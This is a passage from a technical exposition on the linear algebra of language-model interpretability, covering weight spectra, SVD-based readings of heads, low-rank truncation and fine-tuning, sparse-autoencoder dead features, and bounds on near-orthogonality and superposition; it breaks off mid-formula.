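- A matrix of rank one has the steepest possible spectrum and loses nothing when truncated to rank one. Fine-tuning can still add a small multiple of the identity to it, which is a change of rank 1,000.

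### Spectra of trained weights

Training can change a weight spectrum only slightly. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a 12-layer, 768-dimensional model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words. They counted how many singular values of the attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ were needed to reach 99% of the sum of squares. The count fell from 590–592 at the start to 550–575 after 30,000 steps. They describe this as compression into a lower-dimensional subspace.

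The starting count reflects only the random initial weights, since the Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 592 for a random square matrix of this size. The count falls by only 3–7% from there, but it barely responds to growth at the top of the spectrum. If a few directions grew until they held a quarter of the sum of squares, and the rest stayed random, the count would fall only to about 575. If they held just under half, it would fall to about 550. Training could therefore have made some directions in these matrices very strong, and the stable rank would be a better test of this.

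*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) compared eleven trained GPT-2-style models in several languages. The effective rank, computed from singular values, dropped in the last few layers, most sharply in $W_O$ and the MLP's $W_{\text{out}}$, the two matrices that write to the residual stream. The overall size of these two matrices also grew almost linearly with depth.

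They then tested whether such a spectrum helps a model learn by starting new models from random matrices with sizes and singular values meant to imitate trained ones. Perplexity was 22.24, or 21.93 with more realistic sizes, compared with 21.68 from a standard start. They ran one random seed per method, so the small differences may be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit. Their formula also makes the singular values decay most in the first layer and not at all in the last, which seems to reverse the trend they had measured. Singular values alone probably carry little of what a model learns, because rotating a trained matrix at random on both sides preserves every singular value and destroys what the matrix does.

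### Reading singular vectors as tokens

The singular vectors might say more. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed a simple way to read them:

1. Take a head's product $W_VW_O$, or one of the two MLP matrices.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Keep the singular vectors that live in the residual stream. For $W_VW_O$, use the $v_j$, the directions along which the head writes.
4. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score per token.
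5. List the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens, one list for each end of the direction.

In the later layers of GPT2-medium, about 70–80% of the top 50 directions were judged interpretable. One head in layer 22 had separate token lists for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The list for the top direction usually contained only very common or very rare tokens. Random matrices produced no lists with a recognizable theme.

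Millidge and Black labelled 960 MLP directions by hand and then used GPT-3 to label more, across three sizes of GPT-2. With both methods, more directions were interpretable in later layers. When labelling by hand, they found directions with smaller singular values harder to interpret, whereas GPT-3 found roughly the same share of interpretable directions throughout the top 30 singular values. They acknowledged that GPT-3 tended to find meanings where there were none.

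They also subtracted $\sigma_j u_j^\top v_j$ from a head's matrix (with $u_j$ and $v_j$ as rows). Removing a direction associated with fire lowered the probability of "fire" after a suitable prompt much more than removing other directions did. This is better evidence than a list of tokens, but removing one direction from one head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

As in the output matrix, the orthogonality of singular vectors is a problem, because the features a head handles may overlap. Suppose a head reads "fire" along $r_1$ and "ice" along $r_2$, which are orthogonal, and writes them along $w_1$ and $w_2$, which have a cosine of 0.6. If all four are unit row vectors, the head's matrix is

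$$W = r_1^\top w_1 + r_2^\top w_2.$$

Its singular values are $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.26$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. The first singular vector points along $w_1 + w_2$, so its list mixes fire and ice. The second points along $w_1 - w_2$ and has fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black found a fire–ice pair like this and suggested that the model stores the two concepts in opposite directions. The model may do so, but in this example the SVD creates the opposition from two features that the head writes in similar directions.

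Another problem is that $W_VW_O$ in GPT2-medium has at most 64 singular directions, and the head may handle many more features. The singular vectors can also be unstable. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two vectors gives an equally valid SVD, and if they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix the vectors. The readable lists probably reflect real structure, but a list might be an average over a cluster of related features.

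### Removing singular values

If an input $x$ passes through a matrix $W$, deleting all but the top $k$ singular values changes the output by an average squared amount of

$$\sum_{j>k} \sigma_j^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot u_j)^2\big].$$

How much each singular direction contributes to the output depends on how far the matrix stretches inputs along it (the singular value) and on how large those inputs are. A singular value of 0.1 with typical inputs of size 50 contributes as much as a singular value of 5 with inputs of size 1.

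In 2023 Pratyusha Sharma, Jordan Ash and Dipendra Misra introduced LASER, a method that replaces a single weight matrix with a low-rank approximation and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, removing about 99% of the components of one late MLP matrix raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from about 13% to 24%. They suggested that the small components had been pushing the model towards common words or towards wrong answers of the right type. But they chose the matrix, layer and rank for each task by searching on labelled examples, and truncating early layers often reduced performance. LASER shows that some matrices can be severely truncated without harming performance on some tasks.

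Later work by Max Staats, Matthias Thamm and Bernd Rosenow shows that small singular values can't be assumed to be noise. They compared trained weight spectra with random-matrix predictions and found departures at both ends of the spectrum. The singular vectors with the smallest singular values overlapped with principal components of the activations. Deleting the smallest singular values raised perplexity far more than deleting values from the middle of the spectrum. We would expect this from the formula if the inputs are large along the corresponding directions.

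*Revisiting the Role of Pretrained Weights in Model Merging* (2026) reports that when researchers combine several fine-tuned models into one, the parts of the pretrained weights along the dominant singular vectors are essential for good performance across tasks, though this doesn't mean they are sufficient.

A better truncation accounts for the inputs. If $C = \mathbb{E}[x^\top x]$ is invertible, the rank-$k$ matrix with the smallest average output error comes from truncating the SVD of $C^{1/2}W$ and then multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$. This still minimises error only at the output of one matrix.

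### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds low rank into the change. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, this method trains 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. One of the two smaller matrices starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for some tasks with GPT-3.

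LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change to the weights can be enough, but ordinary fine-tuning can produce changes of much higher rank. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 on code and mathematics and found changes with ranks 10 to 100 times those typical of LoRA. LoRA also doesn't require the original matrix to have low rank. Hu and colleagues found that the learned changes lay mostly outside the top directions of the original weights.

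### Is there a universal weight subspace?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that networks with the same architecture end up in a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their training data and initialization. For each layer, they stack the weight matrices of many models, subtract a mean, and find the top principal components of the pooled rows or columns. They then project each model's weights onto these components, add the mean back, and test how well the rebuilt model performs.

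Their largest experiment on language models used 500 LoRA adapters, all trained on the same Mistral-7B model for different tasks. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variance. Adapters left out of the PCA still worked after being projected onto these directions, but did far worse when projected onto the remaining ones. Low rank alone doesn't explain this, because 500 independent adapters of rank 16 could span all 4,096 dimensions. A shared random seed could explain it. One of LoRA's two matrices starts with random values and may not move far from them, in which case adapters trained from the same seed would share directions whatever their tasks. Repeating the analysis on adapters trained from different seeds would show whether the seed is the cause.

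When a model's full weights are reconstructed from shared directions, the mean may account for some of its accuracy. When Kaushik and colleagues decompose both the rows and the columns, the mean is the average weight matrix over all models. Their 50 LLaMA models were all fine-tuned from LLaMA3-8B, so the average is probably close to the original model, which works well without any shared directions. They mainly report spectra for these models, but they tested reconstruction in vision transformers, which are image models. With 16 directions, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for models included in the analysis and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five others. Testing the mean alone would show how much of this accuracy the 16 directions contribute.

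Fine-tuned copies of one model should also change in similar ways because of how gradients are computed. The gradient for a matrix $W$ that multiplies inputs $x$ is a sum of terms $x^\top g$, where $g$ is the error signal at the output. An update therefore changes only how $W$ acts on directions present in those inputs. Copies of one model have similar hidden states, and much of the variance in those states lies along a few directions, so the updates will overlap even when the tasks are unrelated.

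Testing the claim about different starting points requires networks trained from scratch. The clearest such test in the paper uses nine image classifiers (ResNet-50s), whose mean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9% after projection. The loss is modest, but nine models are few, and a pooled PCA can fit them all by keeping enough directions for each. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the claim. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes its weight matrices but not the function it computes, and nothing in separate training runs makes the order of the units match. Randomly reordering each network's units before the PCA would test how much of the shared subspace reflects anything the networks have in common.

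Kaushik and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't prove universality. It gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace from enough models, but doesn't show that a small one exists. Their results support a shared subspace for changes to one base model, and such a subspace is useful for storage and efficient fine-tuning. The evidence for a universal subspace of language-model weights is weak.

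### Why attention outputs have a lower effective rank

Weight spectra can also help explain activation spectra. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million vectors at each of several points in a model, subtracted the mean, and computed the effective rank from singular values. They left out vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. Leaving these out explains why they found a residual stream of nearly full rank in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where Delisle and Tan, who included the first token, found 97% of the variance along PC1.

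In that layer, the effective rank of the attention outputs was about 2,520, or 62% of the width, compared with around 90% for the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues also projected each type of activation onto its top singular directions and measured the effect on the model's loss. For attention outputs, 39.1% of the dimensions, or about 1,600, recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by setting the activation to zero. The same recovery took 95.3% of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The 99% threshold is probably much stricter for attention in absolute terms, because zeroing one layer's attention output raises the loss far less than zeroing the residual stream. The contrast is therefore real, although 1,600 or 2,500 dimensions is still not a small number.

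To find the cause, they separated the heads' outputs from the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. If $Z$ holds the concatenated head outputs, one row per token, the attention output is $O = ZW_O$. For any unit direction $e$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Oe) = \operatorname{Var}(Z\hat v)\,\|v\|^2, \qquad v = W_O e,\quad \hat v = v/\|v\|.$$

The variance of $O$ along a direction depends on how much variance the heads supply in $Z$ and how strongly $W_O$ passes it on. Along the top directions, the variance of $O$ mostly followed that of $Z$. Along the directions with the least variance, $W_O$ caused most of the decline.

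An untrained $W_O$ would already produce some of this effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W_O$ is square, and random square matrices have many small singular values. If the head outputs varied equally in all directions, a random $W_O$ would give attention outputs with an effective rank of about 80% of the width. The MLP's $W_{\text{out}}$ is 14,336 × 4,096, and a random matrix of that shape would give about 96%. We should therefore expect attention outputs to have the lower effective rank even before training, but training seems to widen the gap. Only 74.7% of the singular values of the trained attention outputs exceed 1% of the largest, compared with about 99% in the random case.

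The pattern has exceptions. In Qwen3-8B on computer code, the effective rank was 2,410 for attention outputs and 2,000 for the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B on mixed text, the figures were 1,122 and 990. The length cutoff may have missed some long vectors, or these residual streams may really be more concentrated.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

The low effective rank can leave part of an SAE's dictionary unused. Wang and colleagues call a dictionary entry dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens. Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those for activations with lower effective rank had more dead entries. The affected SAEs were those for attention outputs in all layers and for MLP outputs in the last two layers.

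The dictionary entries of an SAE usually start as random directions. For attention outputs, much of a random direction lies in dimensions where the data hardly vary, so the entry may never score high enough to be selected and trained. Wang and colleagues start every entry inside the active subspace, the span of the top singular directions $V_k$ of the activations. They replace the decoder $W_D$ with $W_D V_k V_k^\top$ and set the encoder to its transpose. In most experiments, $k$ was 768 out of 4,096 dimensions. Later training can move the entries out of this subspace.

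With 32,768 entries, the average number of dead ones fell from 16,144 to 4, and the normalised squared error fell from 0.334 to 0.317. Starting in a random subspace made the results worse, so the choice of subspace matters. In blind ratings, sampled entries were about as interpretable as before. With a million entries, combining the new starting directions with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates an entry only when it is active, reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%. The new starting directions alone still left many entries dead.

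Effective rank is unlikely to be the only cause of dead entries. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank after layer 15 (3,611) as after layer 23 (3,634). But in SAEs with 32,768 entries and 32 active at a time, 46% of the entries were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved. Their method helped little when training began with many active entries and gradually reduced the number.

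These vectors have an effective rank of about 2,500, but an SAE for them has more than 32,000 live entries. This also shows that a sparse description of the vectors can use far more directions than their effective rank.

### Sparse weights

A matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero, whatever its rank. A large identity matrix is sparse and has full rank, while a matrix of ones is dense and has rank one. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating a diagonal matrix with unequal entries usually makes most of its entries nonzero but leaves its singular values unchanged, so we can't tell from the singular values whether the weights are sparse. Even in fixed coordinates, the singular values of a large random matrix with 1% nonzero entries have nearly the same distribution, up to scale, as those of a dense random matrix.

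Sparse weights can make a model's computation easier to trace, because each unit has few connections. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the sparsest of which had only about one nonzero weight in a thousand. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. For simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss.

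One task was to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, an early MLP had one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The mechanism is complete and readable, and removing its parts broke the behaviour.

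Gao and colleagues estimated that their weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability. Their results show that a transformer can do these tasks with small circuits, but ordinary dense models may do them differently.

### Splitting weights into simple components

Parameter decomposition aims to find such mechanisms in a model that someone has already trained. In stochastic parameter decomposition, which Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced in 2025, each weight matrix becomes a sum of components of rank one:

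$$W = \sum_c a_c^\top b_c.$$

The SVD also writes $W$ as a sum of components, but in this method the components needn't be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the rank of $W$. For each input, a small network estimates how much each component matters. Training then shrinks the components rated unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. Another penalty keeps the number of important components per input low. The 2025 paper tested the method mainly on toy networks with known mechanisms, which are much easier to decompose than a large language model.

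The fire-and-ice head shows how the penalty can distinguish between sums that give the same matrix. If a text mentions only fire, the input lies along $r_1$, halfway between the SVD's two input directions, so the SVD needs both of its components to produce the right output. The sum $r_1^\top w_1 + r_2^\top w_2$ needs only one. If a text mentions fire and ice equally, the SVD needs one component and the other sum needs two. The penalty therefore favours the original features as long as they usually occur separately, and the weight matrix alone does not show whether they do.

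## Near-orthogonality: what it means and when it is informative

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be orthogonal, but the overlaps can be small. Two directions are near-orthogonal if their cosine is close to zero but not exactly zero. Researchers have found such cosines among token embeddings and weight vectors, and often take them as a sign of superposition. But almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are near-orthogonal, so a small cosine means little unless we compare it with what we'd expect by chance.

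### How many directions fit

Suppose $u$ is a fixed unit vector in $d$ dimensions and $v$ is a unit vector drawn at random from all directions. If we rotate the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared cosine averages $1/d$. The cosine averages 0, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$. This is 0.036 for $d = 768$ and 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle.

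Large cosines are very rare. The probability that a random pair has a cosine above $\varepsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2\exp(-\varepsilon^2 d/2)$, a bound that Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives from the moments of the cosine. Now draw $m$ random vectors. They form fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, and the probability that at least one pair exceeds $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the sum of the probabilities for each pair (the union bound):

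$$P(\text{some } |\cos| > \varepsilon) < m^2\exp(-\varepsilon^2 d/2).$$

If $m$ is at most $\exp(\varepsilon^2 d/4)$, the right-hand side is at most 1, so some set of $m$ vectors has all its pairwise cosines within $\varepsilon$ of zero. For $d = 4{,}096$ this gives about 28,000 vectors at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $6\times10^{17}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Although the bound grows exponentially with $d$, for $d = 768$ it gives only 6 and about 2,200 vectors at the same values of $\varepsilon$. The 768 coordinate axes already exceed the first of these figures, with cosines of exactly zero.

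There is also a limit in the other direction. Once $m$ exceeds $d$, the Welch bound requires

$$\max_{i\ne j}|\cos(a_i,a_j)| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short proof. The $m \times m$ matrix of cosines has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $m$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least $m^2/d$. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the $m$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $m^2/d - m$ for the squares of the other $m(m-1)$ entries, and the largest of these squares is at least their average. The proof doesn't show which pair overlaps or whether that overlap does any harm.

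Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that only very regular arrangements reach the bound, in which every pair has the same absolute cosine. For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions the bound is 0.0156, almost exactly $1/\sqrt d$, the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors. Random directions therefore have nearly the smallest average squared overlap possible, and a better arrangement can only reduce the rare large cosines. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states a stronger version of the bound, which gives 0.0185 for a billion vectors.

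Optimisation can make the largest cosine between vectors in a set much smaller than it is in random sets. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, used gradient descent to reduce the largest cosine in sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, Guha's fitted formulas give a largest cosine of 0.088 for the best of 1,000 random sets and 0.025 after optimisation.

### Interference between active features

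These counts concern pairs, but a hidden state contains many features at once. If we read feature $i$ by taking the inner product of the hidden state with the unit vector $a_i$, we get

$$x\cdot a_i = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\cos(a_i,a_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. If $k$ other features are active with strength 1 and the directions are random, each term has variance $1/d$, so the interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$. For $k = 64$ and $d = 4{,}096$ this is 0.125.

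An active feature's own reading is 1, so suppose we count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. An inactive feature crosses that threshold only when interference exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. If the model has a million features, about 32 inactive ones will be counted as present on every text, half as many as the 64 that are active.

The largest interference among $m$ features is about $\sqrt{2k\ln(m)/d}$, so it grows with the number of features. Substituting the packing count $m = \exp(\varepsilon^2d/4)$ gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/2}$, which is 0.57 for the 28,000 features with cosines below 0.1 and 1.13 for the $6\times10^{17}$ with cosines below 0.2. In the second case, some absent features would give higher readings than a feature at full strength, so linear readings can't identify which 64 features are active, even though all the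 directions fit in the space. They could if only about a dozen features were active.

### How many features can be stored and read

Garg and colleagues turned this into theorems in February 2026. They consider features with strengths between −1 and 1, at most $k$ of them active at a time, and require every linear reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true strength for every possible combination of active features. If all cosines are below $\varepsilon/k$, the interference stays below $\varepsilon$ even when every overlap has the same sign. Putting $\varepsilon/k$ into the packing count gives

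$$m = \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{4k^2}\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad d = \frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

So on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough. Their harder result is a nearly matching lower bound. The model needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, even if it uses different directions to read features than to write them.

The proof uses the matrix of inner products between reading and writing directions, which has rank at most $d$. A low-rank matrix with diagonal entries near 1 must have sizeable entries off the diagonal, and the same is true for every large subset of the features. So if $d$ is too small, some feature has sizeable overlaps with at least $2k$ others, and at least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign. A text with exactly those $k$ features active would produce a wrong reading. Adding a bias and a ReLU (a function that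 sets negative numbers to zero) doesn't prevent this error.

Garg and colleagues correctly conclude that a layer can store exponentially many features, but the exponent contains $d/k^2$ rather than $d$. With 4,096 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.5, the formula above gives 8.9 million features if 4 are active at a time. If 8 are active, it gives 55, far fewer than the 4,096 that an orthogonal arrangement can hold. If 64 are active, $d/k^2$ is 1 and the construction is useless.

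Later results give more room by dropping the requirement that every combination must work. In August 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied features that are either on or off, with a ReLU reading that has to identify exactly which ones are on. If any set of active features may occur, their guarantees cover about $\sqrt d$ of them. If each feature is active independently at random, they cover up to order $d/\log m$ for almost all texts. In September, Vompa proved that for any set of $k$ features fixed in advance, random directions keep the interference below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

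$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this allows 26 active features, compared with 4 if every combination must work.

Which figure is more realistic depends on whether features that occur together also tend to have overlapping directions. In text they probably do, since "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together and may also have similar directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models systematically align related features instead of keeping them apart. Vompa acknowledges that nobody knows how closely language models match the theorem's conditions.

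A nonlinear method could read more features from the same number of dimensions. Classical results from compressed sensing, which recovers sparse vectors from few measurements, show that order $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for every combination. A standard SAE can't take advantage of this, because its encoder makes one linear reading per entry and then applies a threshold. Vompa tested two encoders that refine their estimates over several steps on a layer of Qwen3-4B. Replacing the activations with the output of a standard SAE raised the model's loss by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with one iterative encoder and 0.132 with the other, given the same amount of computation. If the model stored features too densely for linear readings, we might expect both iterative encoders to help. All three SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance, but this score is hard to interpret in Qwen models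 because one direction can hold nearly all of the variance.

Storing features is also easier than using them. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer with $d_2$ neurons makes only $d_2$ linear readings, however many features are available to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for some families of yes-or-no tasks, computing the answers takes more width than storing them.

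### Small cosines and the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues' correction for small samples relied on a link between cosines and the participation ratio, which comes from an exact identity. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent draws from a centred cloud with covariance $\Sigma$, written as columns. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[x^\top (yy^\top) x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[x^\top\Sigma x\big] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma).$$

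Dividing the first by the square of the second gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top y)^2\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\big)^2} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}}.$$

If the vectors have roughly equal lengths, the left-hand side is the mean squared cosine. A participation ratio of 50 therefore means typical cosines of about 0.14, and the ratio of 398 in Wang's single-layer model means about 0.05. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) uses the same algebra to prove the Welch bound from the inequality $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) \ge \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2/d$ (up to scaling), which means that a participation ratio can't exceed $d$.

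If a model's centred hidden states are near-orthogonal, this mostly shows that the participation ratio is large, which can happen without any superposition. For example, suppose a model has 100 orthogonal features, each of which is independently +1 or −1 on every text. The participation ratio is 100, and the cosine between two typical hidden states is about 0.1 in magnitude. Almost all pairs of the $2^{100}$ possible hidden states are near-orthogonal, but the model has only 100 features.

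To learn about features from cosines, we need to compare them with the cosines of random vectors that have the same covariance. The spectrum fixes the mean squared cosine (again for equal lengths), so any difference must be in the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50,000 token embeddings in 768 dimensions form groups of ten, with cosines of 0.5 inside each group and random directions otherwise. Pairs from the same group are only 0.02% of all pairs, and they raise the mean squared cosine by about 3%. Random vectors with a matching spectrum would have practically no cosines near 0.5, since that is about 14 standard deviations from zero. In this example, only the few large cosines are informative, because random vectors would also have most of their cosines near zero.

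### Two readings of near-orthogonality

Guha uses a model's token embeddings to estimate how many directions the model has room for. He sets the overlap $\varepsilon$ that the model tolerates to the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, which is 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. At that $\varepsilon$, a packing formula for optimised vectors gives 40 million directions, while the formula for random vectors gives only 277, fewer than the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Guha infers that training packs the embeddings much more efficiently than chance.

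This inference seems wrong, because the packing formulas apply to the largest cosine in a set, and many pairs have cosines more than two standard deviations above the mean. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the mean cosine plus two standard deviations is 0.031, regardless of the number of vectors. The same measure for Llama's embeddings is more than twice as large, so they are less orthogonal than random vectors and their small cosines need no special explanation.

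Guha also finds that wider models tend to have a smaller $\varepsilon$ and suggests, among other possibilities, that they give up capacity for stability. For random vectors, $\varepsilon$ also falls with width, from 0.044 at 2,048 dimensions to 0.022 at 8,192. Another group of models has $\varepsilon$ above 0.2, but their mean cosines are usually between 0.1 and 0.9, which indicates a shared mean that centring would remove. Guha describes the threshold as a heuristic and the absolute capacities as unreliable.

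*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) proposes that GPT-2 computes by adding and transforming near-orthogonal concept vectors. Part of the evidence is that multiplying the model's weight matrices by their own transposes gives matrices with strong diagonals. Random matrices would give similarly strong diagonals, because the inner product of two random vectors of equal length in 768 dimensions is typically about 1/28 of their squared length.

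They also tried to rebuild the input weights of individual neurons as unweighted sums of token embeddings. For more than 80% of first-layer neurons, the sum had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real weights. This is easier than it sounds because the vocabulary is large. For any direction in 768 dimensions, the sum of the 40 closest of 50,257 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.6 with it, though this is only a rough comparison because their search followed somewhat different rules. The words the search picked are better evidence. One neuron's list is mostly first names, and another's contains "remarked", "commented" and "complained". When they set one neuron's output to zero, the score of "to" fell after "In relation" but not after a different prompt. Neither the word lists nor this result depends on the diagonals.

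### From near-orthogonality to superposition

The general argument that small cosines show superposition has four premises:

1. The measured vectors are near-orthogonal.
2. Training made them so, and they would not have been near-orthogonal otherwise.
3. These vectors are the directions of features.
4. There are more features than dimensions, and the model can tell them apart.

Measurements often support the claim that the vectors are near-orthogonal, at least in the usual coordinates. Showing that training is responsible is much harder, because random initial weights are also near-orthogonal, and a large participation ratio is enough to make hidden states near-orthogonal.

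The vectors may not be feature directions. A token's embedding probably combines several features, such as being an animal and being plural, and a neuron may respond to a mixture of features. SAE dictionary entries are better candidates, but their near-orthogonality could be left over from random initialisation. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random start scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

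Counting the vectors doesn't establish that there are more features than dimensions. A token table has more rows than columns because the model's designers chose a large vocabulary, and researchers also choose the size of an SAE's dictionary. Shi and colleagues define superposition as requiring that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder from a stated class recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Cosines measure only the overlap, and small cosines are odd evidence even for that, because exactly orthogonal features have the smallest cosines and are not in superposition. Language models may well use superposition, but the evidence for it has to come from recovering features and intervening on them.

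Near-orthogonality isn't necessary for superposition either, as Garg and colleagues prove. A simple version of their construction starts with unit vectors $c_i$ that overlap little enough for linear reading. Add two new dimensions with unit vectors $a^*$ and $b^*$, and let the model write feature $i$ along $a_i$ and read it along $b_i$:

$$a_i = c_i + 3a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + 3b^*.$$

The inner product $b_i\cdot a_j$ is still $c_i\cdot c_j$, so every reading is exactly as accurate as before. But any two writing directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two reading directions. The writing and reading directions of the same feature have a cosine of only 0.1.

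PCA would give a misleading picture of this model. With 64 features active at strength 1, the hidden state has a component of 192 along $a^*$, while the rest has a length of about 8. Without centring, one direction would account for 99.8% of the squared length, although the model stores as many features as before.

The construction needs long vectors. Here both $a_i$ and $b_i$ have length $\sqrt{10}$, and any noise along $b^*$ enters the reading three times as strongly. Garg and colleagues show that if all writing and reading vectors have length at most $\gamma$, the two vectors of one feature must have a cosine of at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. When the lengths are close to 1 and the readings are accurate, writing and reading directions nearly coincide, and different features must be near-orthogonal. Superposition with linear reading therefore implies small cosines between features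 only if the vectors' lengths are limited, which one would have to check in a real model.

### Cosines depend on the inner product

Whether two directions are near-orthogonal depends on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier example, a model writes "cat" along $(1,0)$ and "happy" along $(1,1)$, which have a cosine of 0.71. The map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x-y,\,y)$ turns them into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are orthogonal. If we also change the probes from $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, every reading stays the same.

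Multiplying a hidden state by any invertible matrix $D$ and the next layer's weights by $D^{-1}$ does not change the output. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this in two small image classifiers. In one, which recognises handwritten digits, the cosines between hidden states changed by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same. In the other, a stronger distortion changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of images. Cain concludes that cosine similarity is a property of the chosen coordinates, not of the function the network computes.

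The objection is weaker for the residual stream of a transformer, because each block first divides its input by the input's Euclidean length, and most matrices $D$ would change that length in a way the weights can't undo. Rotations are still possible in a model such as Llama 2, which rescales without subtracting a mean, but they leave all cosines unchanged. Nothing rescales the vectors between $W_V$ and $W_O$ inside an attention head, so the weights can undo any invertible $D$ there, and cosines between value vectors mean very little. Cain notes that normalisation may restrict which $D$ are possible, but did not test transformers.

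The output layer raises the question in another form. Logits depend on inner products between a hidden state and the tokens' output vectors, never on inner products between two output vectors. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, one can apply an invertible matrix $A$ to all the output vectors and its inverse transpose to the hidden states, and the model's predictions stay the same. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed to settle the choice by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary them independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their requirement that such concepts be orthogonal under what they call the causal inner product. Their concrete version is

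$$\langle u,v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} v,$$

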